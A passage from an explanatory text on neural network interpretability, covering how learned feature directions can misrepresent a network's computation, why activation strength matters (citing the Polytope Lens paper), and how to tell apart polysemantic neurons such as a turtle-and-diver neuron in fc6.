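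A more serious worry is that the directions may not reflect what the network does. A single feature that points along all four neurons would copy (1, 1, 1, 1) with an activation of only 2. If turtles often appeared with lamps, the penalty would favour this combined feature, even though no neuron in the next layer detects the combination. A good copy doesn't rule this out, so researchers also need to put the copy back into the network to check whether it stays accurate, and then remove single directions to see which classes it recognises less well.

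A feature's strength can matter as well as its direction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* notes that scaling a layer's outputs can switch neurons in later layers on or off. In the example, a turtle at half strength gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The turtle neuron calculates 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 and stays off, even though the direction is the same as at full strength.

If a neuron's effective weights for many photographs fell into a few groups, such as one for turtles and another for bells, the neuron would not simply be following its input. But the dog neuron that responds to an ear or a snout would produce groups too. The two neurons differ in how the rest of the network uses their output. The next layer can treat an ear and a snout alike, but it has to distinguish a turtle from a bell, which it can do only by also using the outputs of other neurons such as B and C. For the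 turtle-and-diver neuron in fc6, a useful next step would be to record which other neurons are on when it responds to turtles and which are on when it responds to bells.
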